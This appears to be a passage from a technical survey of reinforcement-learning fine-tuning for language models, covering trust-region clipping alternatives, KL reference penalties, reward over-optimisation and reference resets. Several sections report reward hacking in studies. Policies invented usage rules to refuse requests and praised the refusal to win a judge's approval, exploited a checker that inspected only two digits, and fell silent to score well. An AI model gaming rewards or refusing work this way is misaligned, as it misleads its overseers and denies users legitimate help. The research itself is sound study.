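This explanation is hard to assess because Yao and colleagues report using a threshold of 12.5 in their main runs. A probability cannot change by more than 1, so with that threshold the factor in their formula would stay between 0.92 and 1.08 and could never reverse an update. The value 12.5 may be the whole coefficient 1/(2δ), which would make δ equal to 0.04, but the published text defines 12.5 as the threshold.

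### Projecting the distribution

*TROLL*, introduced earlier, projects each proposed distribution back inside a KL limit. The solution is a weighted average of the old and proposed log-probabilities:

log projected = (η × log old + log proposed) / (η + 1) + constant,

where the constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. A larger η puts the result closer to the old distribution. The software searches for the single number η that brings the KL exactly to the limit, and it skips the search when the proposal is already inside.

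By Pinsker's inequality, a KL limit of 0.045 nats keeps TV at or below 0.15. If each change leaves the other tokens' relative probabilities the same, the rare token's KL is 0.036 nats, which is below the limit, so the projection does not affect it. The common token's KL is 0.43 nats, and an η of about 0.89 raises its probability from 0.80 to 0.95. That is only 0.04 below its old value, so the KL limit is much stricter here than the TV limit it guarantees.

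Clipping discards the gradient of a token outside the limit, whereas TROLL differentiates through the projection and keeps some of it. The projected probabilities exist only during training, so the objective includes a term that trains the underlying model to match them, to keep it from drifting.

A full projection for a Qwen3 model would need 151,936 probabilities at every position. TROLL instead keeps the most likely tokens until they cover 99.999% of the probability or their number reaches 64. This usually takes 5 to 10 tokens. The TROLL paper estimates that the resulting error in the KL is about a hundredth of the limit. Keeping at most 16 tokens made training worse, and keeping up to 256 used more computing resources without improving the results.

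The table compares the projection with clipping under five ways of estimating advantages. It gives average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks after training on 16,000 problems.

| Advantage method | Qwen3-8B, clipping | Qwen3-8B, TROLL | Qwen2.5-7B, clipping | Qwen2.5-7B, TROLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 54.1 | 55.1 | 31.3 | 35.0 |
| Dr. GRPO | 54.9 | 54.6 | 31.7 | 35.9 |
| PPO | 50.8 | 59.1 | 31.9 | 34.9 |
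| GSPO | 0.0 | 58.0 | 12.7 | 33.3 |
| REINFORCE++ | 52.0 | 57.8 | 31.1 | 34.4 |

TROLL did better in nine of the ten comparisons, though on Qwen3-8B it made little difference to GRPO and Dr. GRPO. The gains were larger on programming problems, where GRPO with TROLL scored 7 to 18 percentage points higher than GRPO with clipping across several sizes of Qwen3. TROLL's projection changed roughly as many tokens as clipping did, so restricting more tokens does not explain the improvement. The largest model tested had 14 billion parameters, and none of the models used a mixture of experts, an architecture in which the mismatch between sampler and trainer is usually worse.

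### Which way the next step goes

DPPO measures distance with a divergence, but its top-K version still uses the sampled token's ratio to decide whether an update would increase that distance. *Predictive Divergence Masks for LLM RL* (Zhou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that this test can be wrong.

Suppose the old probabilities of three tokens are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, and the current ones are 0.7, 0.25 and 0.05. The model sampled the second token, which has a positive advantage. Its ratio is 1.25, so DPPO treats a further rise as a move away from the old distribution. But the rise would take most of its probability from the first token, which has gone up too much, and the KL divergence of the old distribution from the new one would fall. Zhou and colleagues use the stored top-K probabilities to calculate whether the divergence would grow, and mask the token only if it would. They report better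 training across several model sizes and number formats. Their calculation ignores the other tokens in the batch, whose updates change the same weights.

### Changes that add up over a response

The rare token's rise of 0.0099 is harmless at one position. If it happened at each of 1,000 positions in a response, the new policy would write that token about ten times per response instead of once in ten responses. A per-token limit on a ratio or a divergence cannot detect this accumulated change, so several methods measure the change over a longer stretch of text.

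GSPO, which Zheng and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses one ratio for the whole response. It multiplies the ratios of all the tokens and takes the root that corresponds to the response's length:

s = (r₁ × r₂ × … × r_T)^(1/T).

GSPO measures an update by the geometric mean of a response's token ratios. This mean stays close to 1, so the clipping limits are tiny, typically 0.0003 below 1 and 0.0004 above it. Because the reward applies to a whole response, GSPO also clips the response as a whole. However, changes in opposite directions cancel, so a ratio of 2 for one token offsets a ratio of 0.5 for another.

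Trust Region Masking also accepts or rejects whole responses, but it uses the largest KL at any single token, so changes at other tokens cannot offset a large change at one.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *EPIC*, measure the change up to each token instead. Their argument is that a later token cannot affect how likely the model was to reach an earlier one. The prefix ratio at token t is the product r₁ × r₂ × … × rₜ, and EPIC limits the quantity

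ratio − 1 − log(ratio),

which is the k3 estimator of the KL between the old and new distributions of prefixes. The allowance grows in proportion to t, and it is larger when the old policy considered the tokens in the prefix unlikely. As in GSPO, a geometric mean of the ratios then weights the token's gradient.

If every token has a ratio of 1.01 and a typical old probability of 0.8, PPO clips none of them, however long the response is. With the settings Li, Wu and colleagues used, EPIC starts to clip at the 44th token if the advantage is positive. By then, the prefix is 1.55 times as likely as it was under the old policy.

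*Trajectory-Aware Policy Optimization* (Cai, Wu and colleagues, 2026) starts from the same product. It shows that the exact gradient for a token needs a correction for the probability of reaching that point in the text as well as one for the token itself, and that multiplying the two gives the prefix ratio. Its method, TAPO, uses the geometric mean of the token ratios because their product is too noisy. If the ratios are independent with mean 1, and their logarithms are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1, the product's variance after 1,000 tokens is about 22,000.

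The geometric mean removes most of the correction along with the noise. If a prefix of 1,000 tokens has become 100 times as likely, the exact weight is 100 and TAPO's is 1.005. TAPO's benefit therefore probably comes from detecting accumulated drift and clipping it, not from correcting for it. The same applies to EPIC, whose theoretical guarantee assumes the full product.

TAPO limits the average log ratio over the tokens so far. Its clipping range narrows roughly in proportion to 1/√t, where t is the token's position, from 0.2 at the first token to GSPO's tiny limits at the end of the response. The total log ratio it allows still grows, from about 0.2 at the first token to about 1.9 at the 100th and 5.3 at the 1,000th, so TAPO is compatible with the earlier proposal for a limit that is strictest at the start. In tests with a fixed range, 0.2 was too loose for later tokens and GSPO's limits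 were too strict for early ones.

These methods differ from one another in how they treat rare and common tokens. In the table, each response has 1,000 tokens and only the 100th has changed. The typical old probability is 0.8, and TAPO's schedule covers 20,000 tokens.

| Method | Only the rare token has changed | Only the common token has changed |
|---|---|---|
| GSPO | Drops the whole response | Keeps the whole response |
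| Trust Region Masking, KL limit of 0.05 | Keeps the whole response | Drops the whole response |
| EPIC | Drops tokens 100 to 1,000 | Keeps every token |
| TAPO | Drops tokens 100 to about 700 | Keeps every token |

GSPO, EPIC and TAPO still measure change with probability ratios, as PPO does, so they are much less sensitive to changes in common tokens than in rare ones. A rare token can even cause them to lose the gradients of other tokens. Measuring over a longer stretch of text solves the problem of accumulation, but it doesn't correct this uneven sensitivity, which DPPO addresses.

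QUATRO constrains the update separately for each prompt, so the model cannot change greatly on a few prompts while the average change stays small.

### Comparisons across research groups

EPIC and TAPO, which share several authors, each compared their method with a range of others. EPIC trained the 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model on mathematics and averaged three runs. TAPO trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics and on programming. Both used eight gradient steps per batch. Each figure below is an average over four benchmarks. The two mathematics columns share only two benchmarks, so only the rankings within a column are comparable.

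| Method | Mathematics, 8 billion | Programming, 8 billion | Mathematics, 30 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 27.7 | 52.4 | 28.7 |
| CISPO | 30.5 | 51.3 | – |
| DAPO | 34.6 | 54.3 | 35.5 |
| GSPO | 35.1 | 53.7 | 32.8 |
| DPPO | 39.0 | 53.8 | – |
| RIPO | 40.5 | 57.2 | 33.0 |
| TAPO | 41.0 | 58.6 | – |
| EPIC | – | – | 39.3 |

The table includes the closest thing to an independent test of DPPO, since the TAPO team did not help develop it. DPPO beat GRPO by 11 points on mathematics but by only 1.4 on programming, where DAPO did slightly better. DPPO's advantage may therefore depend on the task.

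Rankings also change from one setting to another. RIPO, an earlier method from the same group as TAPO, beat DAPO by about six points on the smaller model and lost to it by 2.5 on the larger one. GSPO beat GRPO in both teams' mathematics tests, but in the TROLL experiments it scored zero on one model, probably more because of the settings than because of GSPO itself.

TAPO's headline gain of 48% over GRPO is relative and amounts to 13 points. Its lead over RIPO on mathematics is half a point. Both teams also chose the best version of each model by its benchmark score, which makes every method look somewhat better than it would on new problems.

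In a separate comparison on the larger model, EPIC scored 38.1. GRPO with Clip-Higher scored 36.8 and 36.4 with two forms of expert replay, and 34.0 without replay. EPIC's advantage over replay is small, but EPIC does not have to store the experts' identities.

Cai and colleagues, whose work on generalised PPO comes from the same group as TAPO, tried to separate the choice of divergence from how it is estimated. For every divergence they tested, multiplying the sampled token's contribution by its old probability worked better than using the ratio alone, which supports DPPO's main argument. The best combination used KL and achieved relative improvements over GRPO of up to 50% on mathematics and 14% on programming. They also found top-K estimates hard to tune, whereas in the DPPO experiments these estimates worked about as well as the binary version.

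Developers have not settled on a unit of measurement. According to Li, Wu and colleagues, the recent models Ling-2.6 and Qwen-AgentWorld use GSPO, while DeepSeek-V4 and GLM-5 clip each token separately.

None of these papers compares DPPO, DRPO, TROLL, EPIC and TAPO with one another. A method's own developers ran nearly every comparison, mostly on mathematics and mostly with Qwen models. DPPO, DRPO and Predictive Divergence Masks share several authors, so their agreement that ratios are a poor measure is not independent confirmation.

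A team without a method of its own could run all five methods on the same models, with the same number of stale updates and several random seeds. It would have to tune every method's threshold equally, whereas the EPIC and TAPO comparisons left the baselines at their default settings. This tuning can matter a lot. When Yao and colleagues trained and sampled with 8-bit numbers, DPPO worked best with a threshold of 0.6, four times the value in their main comparison, and it then performed about as well as DRPO.

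The tasks should include programming, long sequences of tool use and open-ended requests with a learned reward. Half of the runs should use a sampler that matches the trainer exactly. If DPPO's lead over clipping disappeared in those runs, its main benefit would be that small rounding differences between the sampler and trainer rarely trigger its limit. If the lead remained, the ratio would be a poor measure of how much learning changes the policy.

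## Whether the reference penalty prevents reward over-optimisation

In the DPPO runs with a learned reward, the reward kept rising after the responses had begun to get worse. Developers add a reference penalty partly to prevent this. The penalty might simply keep the policy from drifting too far, which a developer could also do by stopping training early. It might also lead to better responses at the same distance from the supervised start. Experiments provide reasonable evidence that the penalty can stop the decline, but little evidence that it improves responses at a given distance.

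### Summaries under a weakening penalty

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained GPT-3 models to summarise Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens. To find out how far they could optimise against their reward model before the summaries got worse, they trained policies with a range of penalty strengths and asked labellers to compare the policies' summaries with human-written ones.

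Under a strong penalty, training improved the summaries. As the penalty weakened, the predicted reward kept rising but the labellers' preference for the summaries fell, and eventually summaries with higher rewards were worse. One policy reached a KL divergence of 250 nats from the supervised model, or more than 5 nats per token, so the tokens it chose were typically over 100 times as likely under the policy as under the supervised model.

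These human judgements are good evidence that large drift does harm. They don't show that a penalty is better than stopping early, because the comparison varied only the penalty.

### A gold reward made by a model

Human labels were too expensive for tracing the whole rise and fall in detail. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore replaced the labellers with InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model, whose scores they called the gold reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses and trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of those labels. They then trained the policy on a proxy's scores while tracking the gold reward.

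They found that the gold reward followed a simple curve in d, the square root of the policy's KL from its starting point:

best-of-n sampling: gold reward = d (a − b d)

reinforcement learning: gold reward = d (a − b log d).

The constant a mainly reflects the early improvement, and b mainly reflects the later decline. For reinforcement learning, the curve peaks where log d = a/b − 1. If a is 1 and b is 0.4, for example, the gold reward peaks at 1.8 when the KL is about 20 nats and returns to its starting level at 148 nats. Larger proxy models had a smaller b and about the same a. If b in the example falls to 0.3, the peak moves to 106 nats and the gold reward there rises to 3.1.

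Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve using up to 1,000 samples per prompt, then confirmed its predictions for up to 60,000. Performance improved and then declined at much higher KL under reinforcement learning than under best-of-n, so a KL that is safe for one method may be unsafe for another.

Most of the reinforcement-learning runs had no reference penalty. When the team added one and varied its strength, the gold reward still depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, measured by KL divergence. The penalty made the policy settle earlier on the same curve, an effect the team describes as "akin to early stopping". At a given KL divergence, the penalty raised the proxy reward but not the gold reward, which widened the gap between the two.

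They warn that this result may be sensitive to hyperparameters. PPO's step limit was also active throughout, and it slowed the policy's drift from the starting model. The limit seemed to cause less over-optimisation than an explicit reference penalty, and they could not explain why.

The same curve also fits methods such as DPO, which train directly on preference pairs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the curve's error was half that of a quadratic fit, with win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of the gold reward.

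### What the best penalised policy does with a wrong reward

The earlier example of three responses shows how the rise and fall can occur even with perfect optimisation. The reference gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the reward model scores them 0, 1 and 2. Suppose the third response is actually worth 0.

| β | Probability of the third response | Average measured reward | Average true reward |
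|---|---|---|---|
| Very large | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.34 | 1.06 | 0.38 |
| 0.5 | 0.66 | 1.59 | 0.27 |
| 0.25 | 0.95 | 1.94 | 0.05 |

The error of 2 multiplies the third response's odds by exp(2/β), which is about 7 when β is 1 and about 3,000 when β is 0.25. Monteiro Paes and colleagues derived the general formula for the true reward lost in this way, and it contains the same exponential factor. A penalty of the right strength therefore prevents the loss in this example, but the right strength depends on the size of the error, which developers don't know.

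### Tests on newer models

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) repeated the design of the GPT-3 experiments with newer models. Their gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI. They fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to predict its scores, then trained Llama-3.1-8B on those predictions with penalty weights of 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. Over-optimisation was similar at every weight.

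This is the most direct recent evidence against the penalty, but two features of GRPO may have weakened the penalty. GRPO uses the incorrect KL gradient described earlier, and it divides advantages by the group's standard deviation. If that deviation is 0.1, a penalty weight of 0.1 restrains the policy only as much as a weight of 0.01 would without the division.

Other recent results are more favourable to the KL penalty. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) used a small reward model for training and a larger one as the true reward. The supervised start scored 16.4 on the true reward, training without a penalty lowered this to 9.2, and training with a KL penalty raised it to 16.8. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) found that the KL penalty worked "decently well", whereas unregularised training usually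 improved only modestly on the supervised start. Penalising the size of the gradient generally worked better than the KL penalty.

These results can be consistent with those of Gao and colleagues. Laidlaw and colleagues report whichever of several penalty strengths gave the highest true reward, and compare it with an unpenalised run that had already over-optimised. A developer who could measure the true reward well enough to choose that strength could also have stopped the unpenalised run when its true reward peaked.

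### Rare responses with enormous rewards

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a small KL divergence from the reference policy does not always limit exploitation. They treat the measured reward as the sum of true quality and an error. If the error has a heavy tail, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than exponentially, a policy can earn an arbitrarily high reward with almost no KL divergence and no improvement in true quality.

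The policy does this by very occasionally producing a response with an enormous error. In each case in the table below, the policy raises its average reward by about 1 or more. The reference exceeds a reward of t with probability 1/t³ in the heavy-tailed case and exp(−t) in the light-tailed case.

| Reward the rare responses exceed | How often the policy gives them | KL, heavy tail | KL, light tail |
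|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 0.08 | 0.94 |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.002 | 1.00 |

The policy can make the KL arbitrarily small by producing rarer and more extreme responses when the tail is heavy, but not when it is light. Kwa and colleagues also proved that weakening the penalty makes true quality grow without limit if quality and error are independent and light-tailed and quality has no upper limit.

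They then examined the tails of the score distributions for two open reward models. Scores for 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model were roughly normally distributed, and so light-tailed. An adversarial search found a text with a higher score, but the chat model would almost never produce it. A policy that used this text 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13 nats from the chat model, and its average reward would rise by less than 0.03. The search covered a tiny fraction of possible texts, so it can't rule out heavy tails, but the results make this failure look unlikely for those models.

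A bounded reward removes the problem. If the reward lies between 0 and 1, Pinsker's inequality implies that a policy with a KL divergence of 0.02 nats from the reference can gain at most 0.1 in expected reward. But bounding the reward can cause a different error when extreme outcomes matter, as they do in financial trading.

Light-tailed errors do not prevent ordinary over-optimisation, because errors are usually related to quality. Suppose true quality follows a normal distribution, and the reward model makes large errors on middling responses but none on very good or very bad ones. The highest scores then go almost entirely to middling responses. Kwa and colleagues think this kind of dependence explains the decline in the gold-reward experiments.

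### A chi-squared limit on visited states

Laidlaw and colleagues propose replacing KL with chi-squared divergence, which is the average under the new policy of

π/π₀ − 1.

They assume only that the measured and true rewards have a correlation r under the reference. If the measured reward rises by G standard deviations, the true reward rises by at least

(1/r) × ( G − √((1 − r²) × χ²) )

of its own standard deviations. With a correlation of 0.8, a measured gain of 1 and a χ² of 1, the guaranteed true gain is 0.5. If χ² is 4, the bound is −0.25, so the true reward might have fallen.

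Chi-squared divergence penalises large increases in the probability of rare responses far more than KL does. In the heavy-tailed example, KL falls from 0.08 to 0.002 as the policy shifts probability to rarer responses, while χ² rises from 100 to 10,000. More generally, G cannot exceed the square root of χ². If the reward has finite variance, a chi-squared limit therefore blocks the exploit that Kwa and colleagues describe.

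The proposal also applies the limit to the states a policy visits, because small changes in actions can add up to very different states. In a simulation of insulin dosing, the reference policy's true reward was −72.6 thousand. The best KL penalty on actions gave a slightly lower reward, −73.4 thousand, while a chi-squared penalty on visited states and actions raised it to −47.6 thousand.

For a chatbot that answers once, limiting visited states is equivalent to limiting actions, so only the choice of divergence matters. In that setting, the chi-squared penalty scored 16.94 and the KL penalty scored 16.81. This difference is smaller than the spread between the KL runs, so it is weak evidence for changing the penalty in ordinary chatbot training. Limiting states rather than actions may matter more for agents that take many steps.

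### A reference that imitates under uncertainty

In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) object to the reference rather than the reward. A model that imitates people must give some probability to actions people would never take, because its training data can't rule those actions out. Suppose people never do something, while the imitator and the new policy each do it 1% of the time. The policy's KL from the imitator is zero, even though its KL from the people is infinite.

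Their main theorem uses an idealised imitator that considers every program that could have produced the human behaviour and gives shorter programs more weight. For each program, a slightly longer one acts identically until some unprecedented event and then maximises the reward. The data can't exclude the longer program because the event has not happened yet.

If the addition takes 20 bits, such programs keep at least about a millionth of the imitator's belief. A policy can then switch to maximising reward for a total penalty of at most 20 bits, or 14 nats, however long it acts. The penalty for switching grows extremely slowly with more training data.

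To see whether anything similar happens in practice, Cohen and colleagues trained a policy to play a teacher in a written conversation. Mixtral, an open model, was both the student and the reference. The reward was the positivity of the student's replies, and an empty reply earned a neutral 0.5. With a fixed penalty, either the policy failed to learn at all, or it found a high-reward strategy and the penalty no longer restrained it. The team therefore built a hard limit into the policy.

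When the policy's KL divergence from the original model was 20 nats over a 256-token conversation, most of the divergence came early. The policy then stayed silent, which kept the student silent too. At 10 nats, it fell silent less consistently. GPT-3.5 rated the original model's teaching better than the 10-nat policy's in 85% of comparisons and better than the 20-nat policy's in 89%.

A KL limit of ten nats over 256 tokens averages only 0.04 nats per token, but it lets the policy always produce a pattern that has a probability of 1 in 22,000 under the reference model. In longer conversations with the same total limit, the policy was silent at least as often. These results are good evidence that developers should monitor total KL over the whole response or conversation.

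The experiment supports only part of the theory, since nothing in it required an unprecedented event. The reference was also a raw pretrained model, whereas a supervised start trained on good teaching would probably make persistent silence less likely and so increase the penalty for it.

Cohen and colleagues suggest a more cautious reference that gives each action the lowest probability assigned by any plausible model of the people. If three plausible models give an action probabilities of 0.1, 0.05 and 0, the reference gives it 0, and no policy with a finite KL divergence from the reference can take it. When the reference's probabilities add up to less than 1, the system asks a person for help with the remaining probability. The guarantee holds only if a correct model of the people is among the plausible ones, and nobody yet knows how to compute such a reference for a language model.

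### More accurate rewards

A better reward reduces the need for a limit. Monteiro Paes and colleagues proved that averaging several reward models brings the policy closer to the one the true reward would produce, if the models' errors cancel on average. The remaining loss shrinks with the square root of the number of models, so halving it takes four times as many. Averaging does not remove errors that all the models share, and shared errors are likely when the reward models come from the same pretrained model.

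Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive a way to be cautious when the reward is uncertain. They replace it with

−β log( average of exp(−r/β) ),

where the average runs over the values the reward might have. If a response is equally likely to be worth 0 or 4, its effective reward is 0.68 when β is 1, although its average is 2. A response certain to be worth 2 keeps its full reward. The method needs an honest estimate of the uncertainty, which ordinary reward models don't supply.

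Developers can also collect new judgements as the policy changes. On the curve fitted by Gao and colleagues, splitting the same distance into four rounds, each with a new reward model, would raise the gold reward in the earlier example from 1.8 to 4.3. This assumes that the curve's constants stay the same in every round, which Gao and colleagues did not test. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) uses a worst-case analysis of possible rewards to decide which responses to have labelled.

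Policies can still fool a more capable judge, so a rising gold score does not prove quality when the gold judge is a model. When Liu and colleagues trained policies on judges that reason before scoring, the policies' scores from the gold judge rose to very high levels. The policies had learned to refuse a request, invent a usage rule that forbade it and then praise the refusal. One of them, built on Llama-3.1-8B, scored about 90% on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a benchmark judged by GPT-4.1.

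### Rewards from a checker

Many developers drop the penalty when a program checks the answers, but checkers make mistakes. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) proved in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that no method relying only on the training record can guarantee fewer accepted errors without risking correct responses. Suppose a checker accepts two kinds of response, one right and one wrong. If the right kind were wrong and the wrong kind right, the checker would give the same rewards, so a rule that suppressed the wrong kind in one case would suppress the right kind in the other. Moya et al. apply the same reasoning to regularisation.

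This is a worst-case result. A supervised start trained on good solutions carries some information about which accepted responses are right, and a penalty can preserve it. The best policy under the penalty keeps the original proportions among responses with equal rewards. If 5% of the accepted responses to a prompt were errors at the start, 5% are errors at the optimum, even when β is tiny. Without a penalty, every mixture of accepted responses earns the same reward, so the objective allows any share of them to be errors.

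In a test by Moya and colleagues, wrong responses that the checker accepted almost entirely replaced correct ones. A small Qwen model had to replace a sequence of digits, and the checker looked only at the last two. In the supervised data, 30% of responses were correct, 30% were wrong but accepted by the checker, and 40% were rejected. After GRPO, the checker accepted 99.4% of the model's responses, but only 2.2% were correct. If the supervised model had reproduced the proportions in its data on every prompt, the best policy under a weak reference penalty would have been correct about half the time.

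That calculation is a reason to reconsider the penalty when the checker is imperfect, but real training may not reach the optimum because all prompts share one set of weights. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) found that an exploit grew more when it worked across more prompts, and that giving each prompt its own copy of the model removed this effect. The protection also depends on the supervised model's initial mix of correct solutions and cheats. If it solves a hard problem once in a million tries and cheats the tests once in a thousand, 99.9% of accepted responses at the optimum still cheat.

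Information about correctness works better. Moya and colleagues audited some accepted responses and used the results to push the policy away from known errors. Accuracy rose to 97.2% when they audited every accepted response and to 95.2% when they audited a quarter of them. The task was artificial and the audits were always right, so these figures show what audits can do under good conditions.

### Comparing policies at equal drift

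Researchers would need to measure the true reward of every run at the same KL from the supervised start to settle whether the penalty does more than stop training early. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) provides a suitable kind of task, in which a program can compute the exact reward for each response and researchers can degrade the checker in a controlled way. A second task should use a learned reward and fresh human judgements, since policies can exploit errors in a gold model.

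Researchers would train models on each task with no reference penalty, with a KL penalty at several strengths, and with a chi-squared penalty. All runs would use the same step limit, and the KL penalty would go in the reward, where its gradient is correct. Researchers would save checkpoints throughout training and record the KL of whole responses separately for each prompt.

If policies trained with and without the penalty had the same true reward at each KL, the penalty would be a form of early stopping. If the penalised policies had higher true reward at the same KL, the penalty would offer protection that early stopping cannot. With a pass/fail checker, the share of accepted responses that are wrong would be especially informative. The theory predicts that a well-optimised penalised run keeps this share near its starting value, whereas an unpenalised run may not.

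The comparison should also reflect what developers can know in practice. Each method would get the same small number of audits to choose its penalty strength β or stopping point, and the researchers would then score the chosen policies on new prompts. A penalty could be worthwhile even if it only stops the drift, as long as a good β is easier to find than a good time to stop.

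## Whether the reference should be fixed, reset or dropped

A penalty towards a fixed model has to be weak enough to let the policy improve and strong enough to keep it from deteriorating, and there may be no penalty weight β that does both. Ma, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner*, saw both problems when training a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with PPO on dialogue and on programming. With a KL penalty towards the starting model, the policy soon stopped changing and its reward levelled off. Without the penalty, the reward rose for a while, then dropped suddenly as the KL rose sharply.

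Another option is to keep the penalty but replace the reference from time to time with a copy of the current policy. The penalty then measures only the drift since the last reset, and it can be strong because the policy never has to move far from any one reference.

### How the best response can disappear

The main theoretical argument for resets comes from Huang, Jiang and colleagues, who also proved the earlier result about REINFORCE stalling. They found that plain policy-gradient training can cause what they call coverage collapse, in which the best response becomes extremely rare while the average reward rises at every step.

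One of their examples has a single prompt and 102 possible responses. The best response earns 1, and the base model gives it with probability 1/16. A decent response earns 0.8 and has probability 1/3. The other 100 earn nothing and share the remaining probability. Each response has its own adjustable score, and the gradient changes that score in proportion to

probability × (reward − average reward).

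The average reward is 0.329 at the start, so the push on the best response is 0.0625 × 0.671 = 0.042, and the push on the decent one is 0.333 × 0.471 = 0.157. The decent response gets almost four times the push because the policy gives it so much more often. One step with a learning rate of 1 raises its probability from 33.3% to 36.9% and the average reward from 0.33 to 0.36, but lowers the probability of the best response from 6.25% to 6.16%.

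As the best response becomes less likely, the gradient on it shrinks too. The calculation uses exact gradients, so unlucky sampling isn't the cause. The reference penalty doesn't affect the first step, because its gradient is zero while the policy and the reference are the same. Later the penalty does favour a response that has become less likely than it was under the reference, but the gradient scales this effect by the response's current probability, which by then is tiny.

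### The theorem and its constants

Huang and colleagues measure coverage by C, the expected number of tries before a model produces a best response, averaged over prompts. They proved that for any error ε up to 1/64, there is a problem with these properties:

- The base model has good coverage, with C = 6.
- Training uses exact gradients, a learning rate α of at most 0.2, and a fixed reference penalty of any strength or none.
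- Before the policy can come within ε of the best possible reward and stay there, its C must exceed e^(1/(4√ε)) / 7.
- The number of gradient steps this takes is at least e^(1/(4√ε)) / (630 α √ε).

The number of steps therefore grows exponentially in 1/√ε. The table gives these minimums for a learning rate of 0.2. Huang and colleagues proved a larger minimum for training without a penalty.

| Error allowed (ε) | Tries needed for a best response at the worst point | Steps with a fixed penalty | Steps with no penalty |
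|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | More than 1.7 | At least 1 | At least 17 |
| 0.001 | More than 380 | At least 680 | At least 4 × 10²⁵ |
| 0.0001 | More than 10 billion | At least 57 billion | About 10²⁷⁰ |

Sampling from the base model would find a best response in six tries on average.

A stronger penalty would hold the policy closer to the base model but keep it from reaching the required reward. In this problem, β can be at most about 2.2ε, so an error of 0.001 requires a β of about 0.002 or less.

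The theorem is less alarming than the table suggests, because the second-best response in the construction earns 1 − 3ε. A policy that gets stuck on it when ε is 0.001 still earns 0.997. The exponential delay applies only to gaining the last 0.3% of reward, and at an error of 0.01 the bound is almost uninformative. In the example with a reward of 0.8, a larger gap also caused a long delay, but it lasted thousands of steps, not billions. Huang and colleagues did not look for coverage collapse in a language model.

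### Small rounds with a moving reference

Their remedy, approximate policy mirror descent (APMD), divides training into rounds. Each round begins by making the current policy π_t the reference, then trains under a strong penalty until the policy is close to the best one for that round. By the formula given earlier for the best policy under a penalty, the target is

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y) × exp(η r(y)),

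where η is 1/β. If every round reached its target exactly, the factors would multiply, and after T rounds the policy would be

π_T(y) ∝ π₀(y) × exp(Tη r(y)).

A best response cannot lose probability in such a round, because no other response has a larger factor. In the example with 102 responses, η is 0.78, which corresponds to a β of 1.28.

| Rounds completed | Best response | Decent response | Average reward |
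|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6% | 33% | 0.33 |
| 1 | 10% | 46% | 0.47 |
| 10 | 47% | 53% | 0.89 |
| 20 | 81% | 19% | 0.96 |
| 30 | 95% | 5% | 0.99 |

Huang and colleagues ran this example with 100 gradient steps per round. The reward reached 0.99 at step 2,911, in the 30th round, as the formula predicts. REINFORCE with a fixed penalty about one-thirtieth as strong needed 7,364 steps.

The policy after T exact rounds is also the best policy under a single fixed penalty of β/T. Resetting the reference therefore has the same optimum as a weak fixed penalty, but it divides training into short stages. In each stage, the target policy is close enough for gradient ascent to find it without losing the best response.

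Real training only approximates each target. Huang and colleagues proved that if every round ends close enough to its target, the remaining error is at most

log(2C) / (ηT),

and that on most prompts, every policy along the way keeps at least half of the base model's probability of a best response. Because C appears inside a logarithm, a poor base model costs surprisingly little. Raising C from 16 to 16,000 only triples the number of rounds.

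However, "close enough" is a strict condition. With C = 16 and 30 rounds, the policy's KL from each target must be below 0.00000025 nats. The example suggests that training can succeed with much less accuracy. With rounds of only 10 steps, the policy reached a reward of 0.99 after 520 steps. It needed 52 rounds instead of 30 because each round fell well short of its target, but each round took a tenth as many steps.

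Rounds can also be too short. If the reference moves after every gradient step, the policy equals the reference each time the software computes the gradient, so the penalty's gradient is always zero and the method becomes ordinary training with no penalty. Huang and colleagues note that current recipes commonly take one to four gradient steps per batch, and they recommend solving each round more fully.

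The complete guarantee, which covers both gradient steps and samples, applies to softmax linear policies. Training these policies changes only the weights on fixed features of each prompt and response, which a network supplies, and the reward is a weighted sum of the same features. The number of steps needed to reach error ε grows at most in proportion to C/ε³, apart from logarithmic factors, so halving the error multiplies this bound by about eight. Training a real language model changes the features too. The analysis also treats a response as a single action and uses simplified versions of PPO and GRPO with raw rewards instead of advantages.

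### What clipping contributes

Huang and colleagues analysed PPO with resets both with and without clipping. In the softmax linear setting, the strong penalty already keeps the importance ratios small, so a suitably wide clipping interval never takes effect.

Clipping helps with more general policies, whose ratios can become very large. A single response with a ratio of 900 could dominate a batch, and averaging out such responses would take a very large number of samples. Clipping caps the weight on each reward, so the number of samples needed depends on the clipping limits instead of the largest ratio. This benefit is statistical, and clipping doesn't make the objective easier to optimize.

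The analysis also links the clipping interval to the penalty. The interval must be wide enough to include each round's target, so for rewards between −R and R it runs from e^(−2ηR) to e^(2ηR). With η = 1/R, the interval for a whole response is 0.14 to 7.4. An upper limit of 1.2 would match a β of about 11R. A developer who strengthens the penalty should therefore tighten the clipping. It is still not known whether clipping alone can prevent coverage collapse.

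### Kimi's squared-loss objectives

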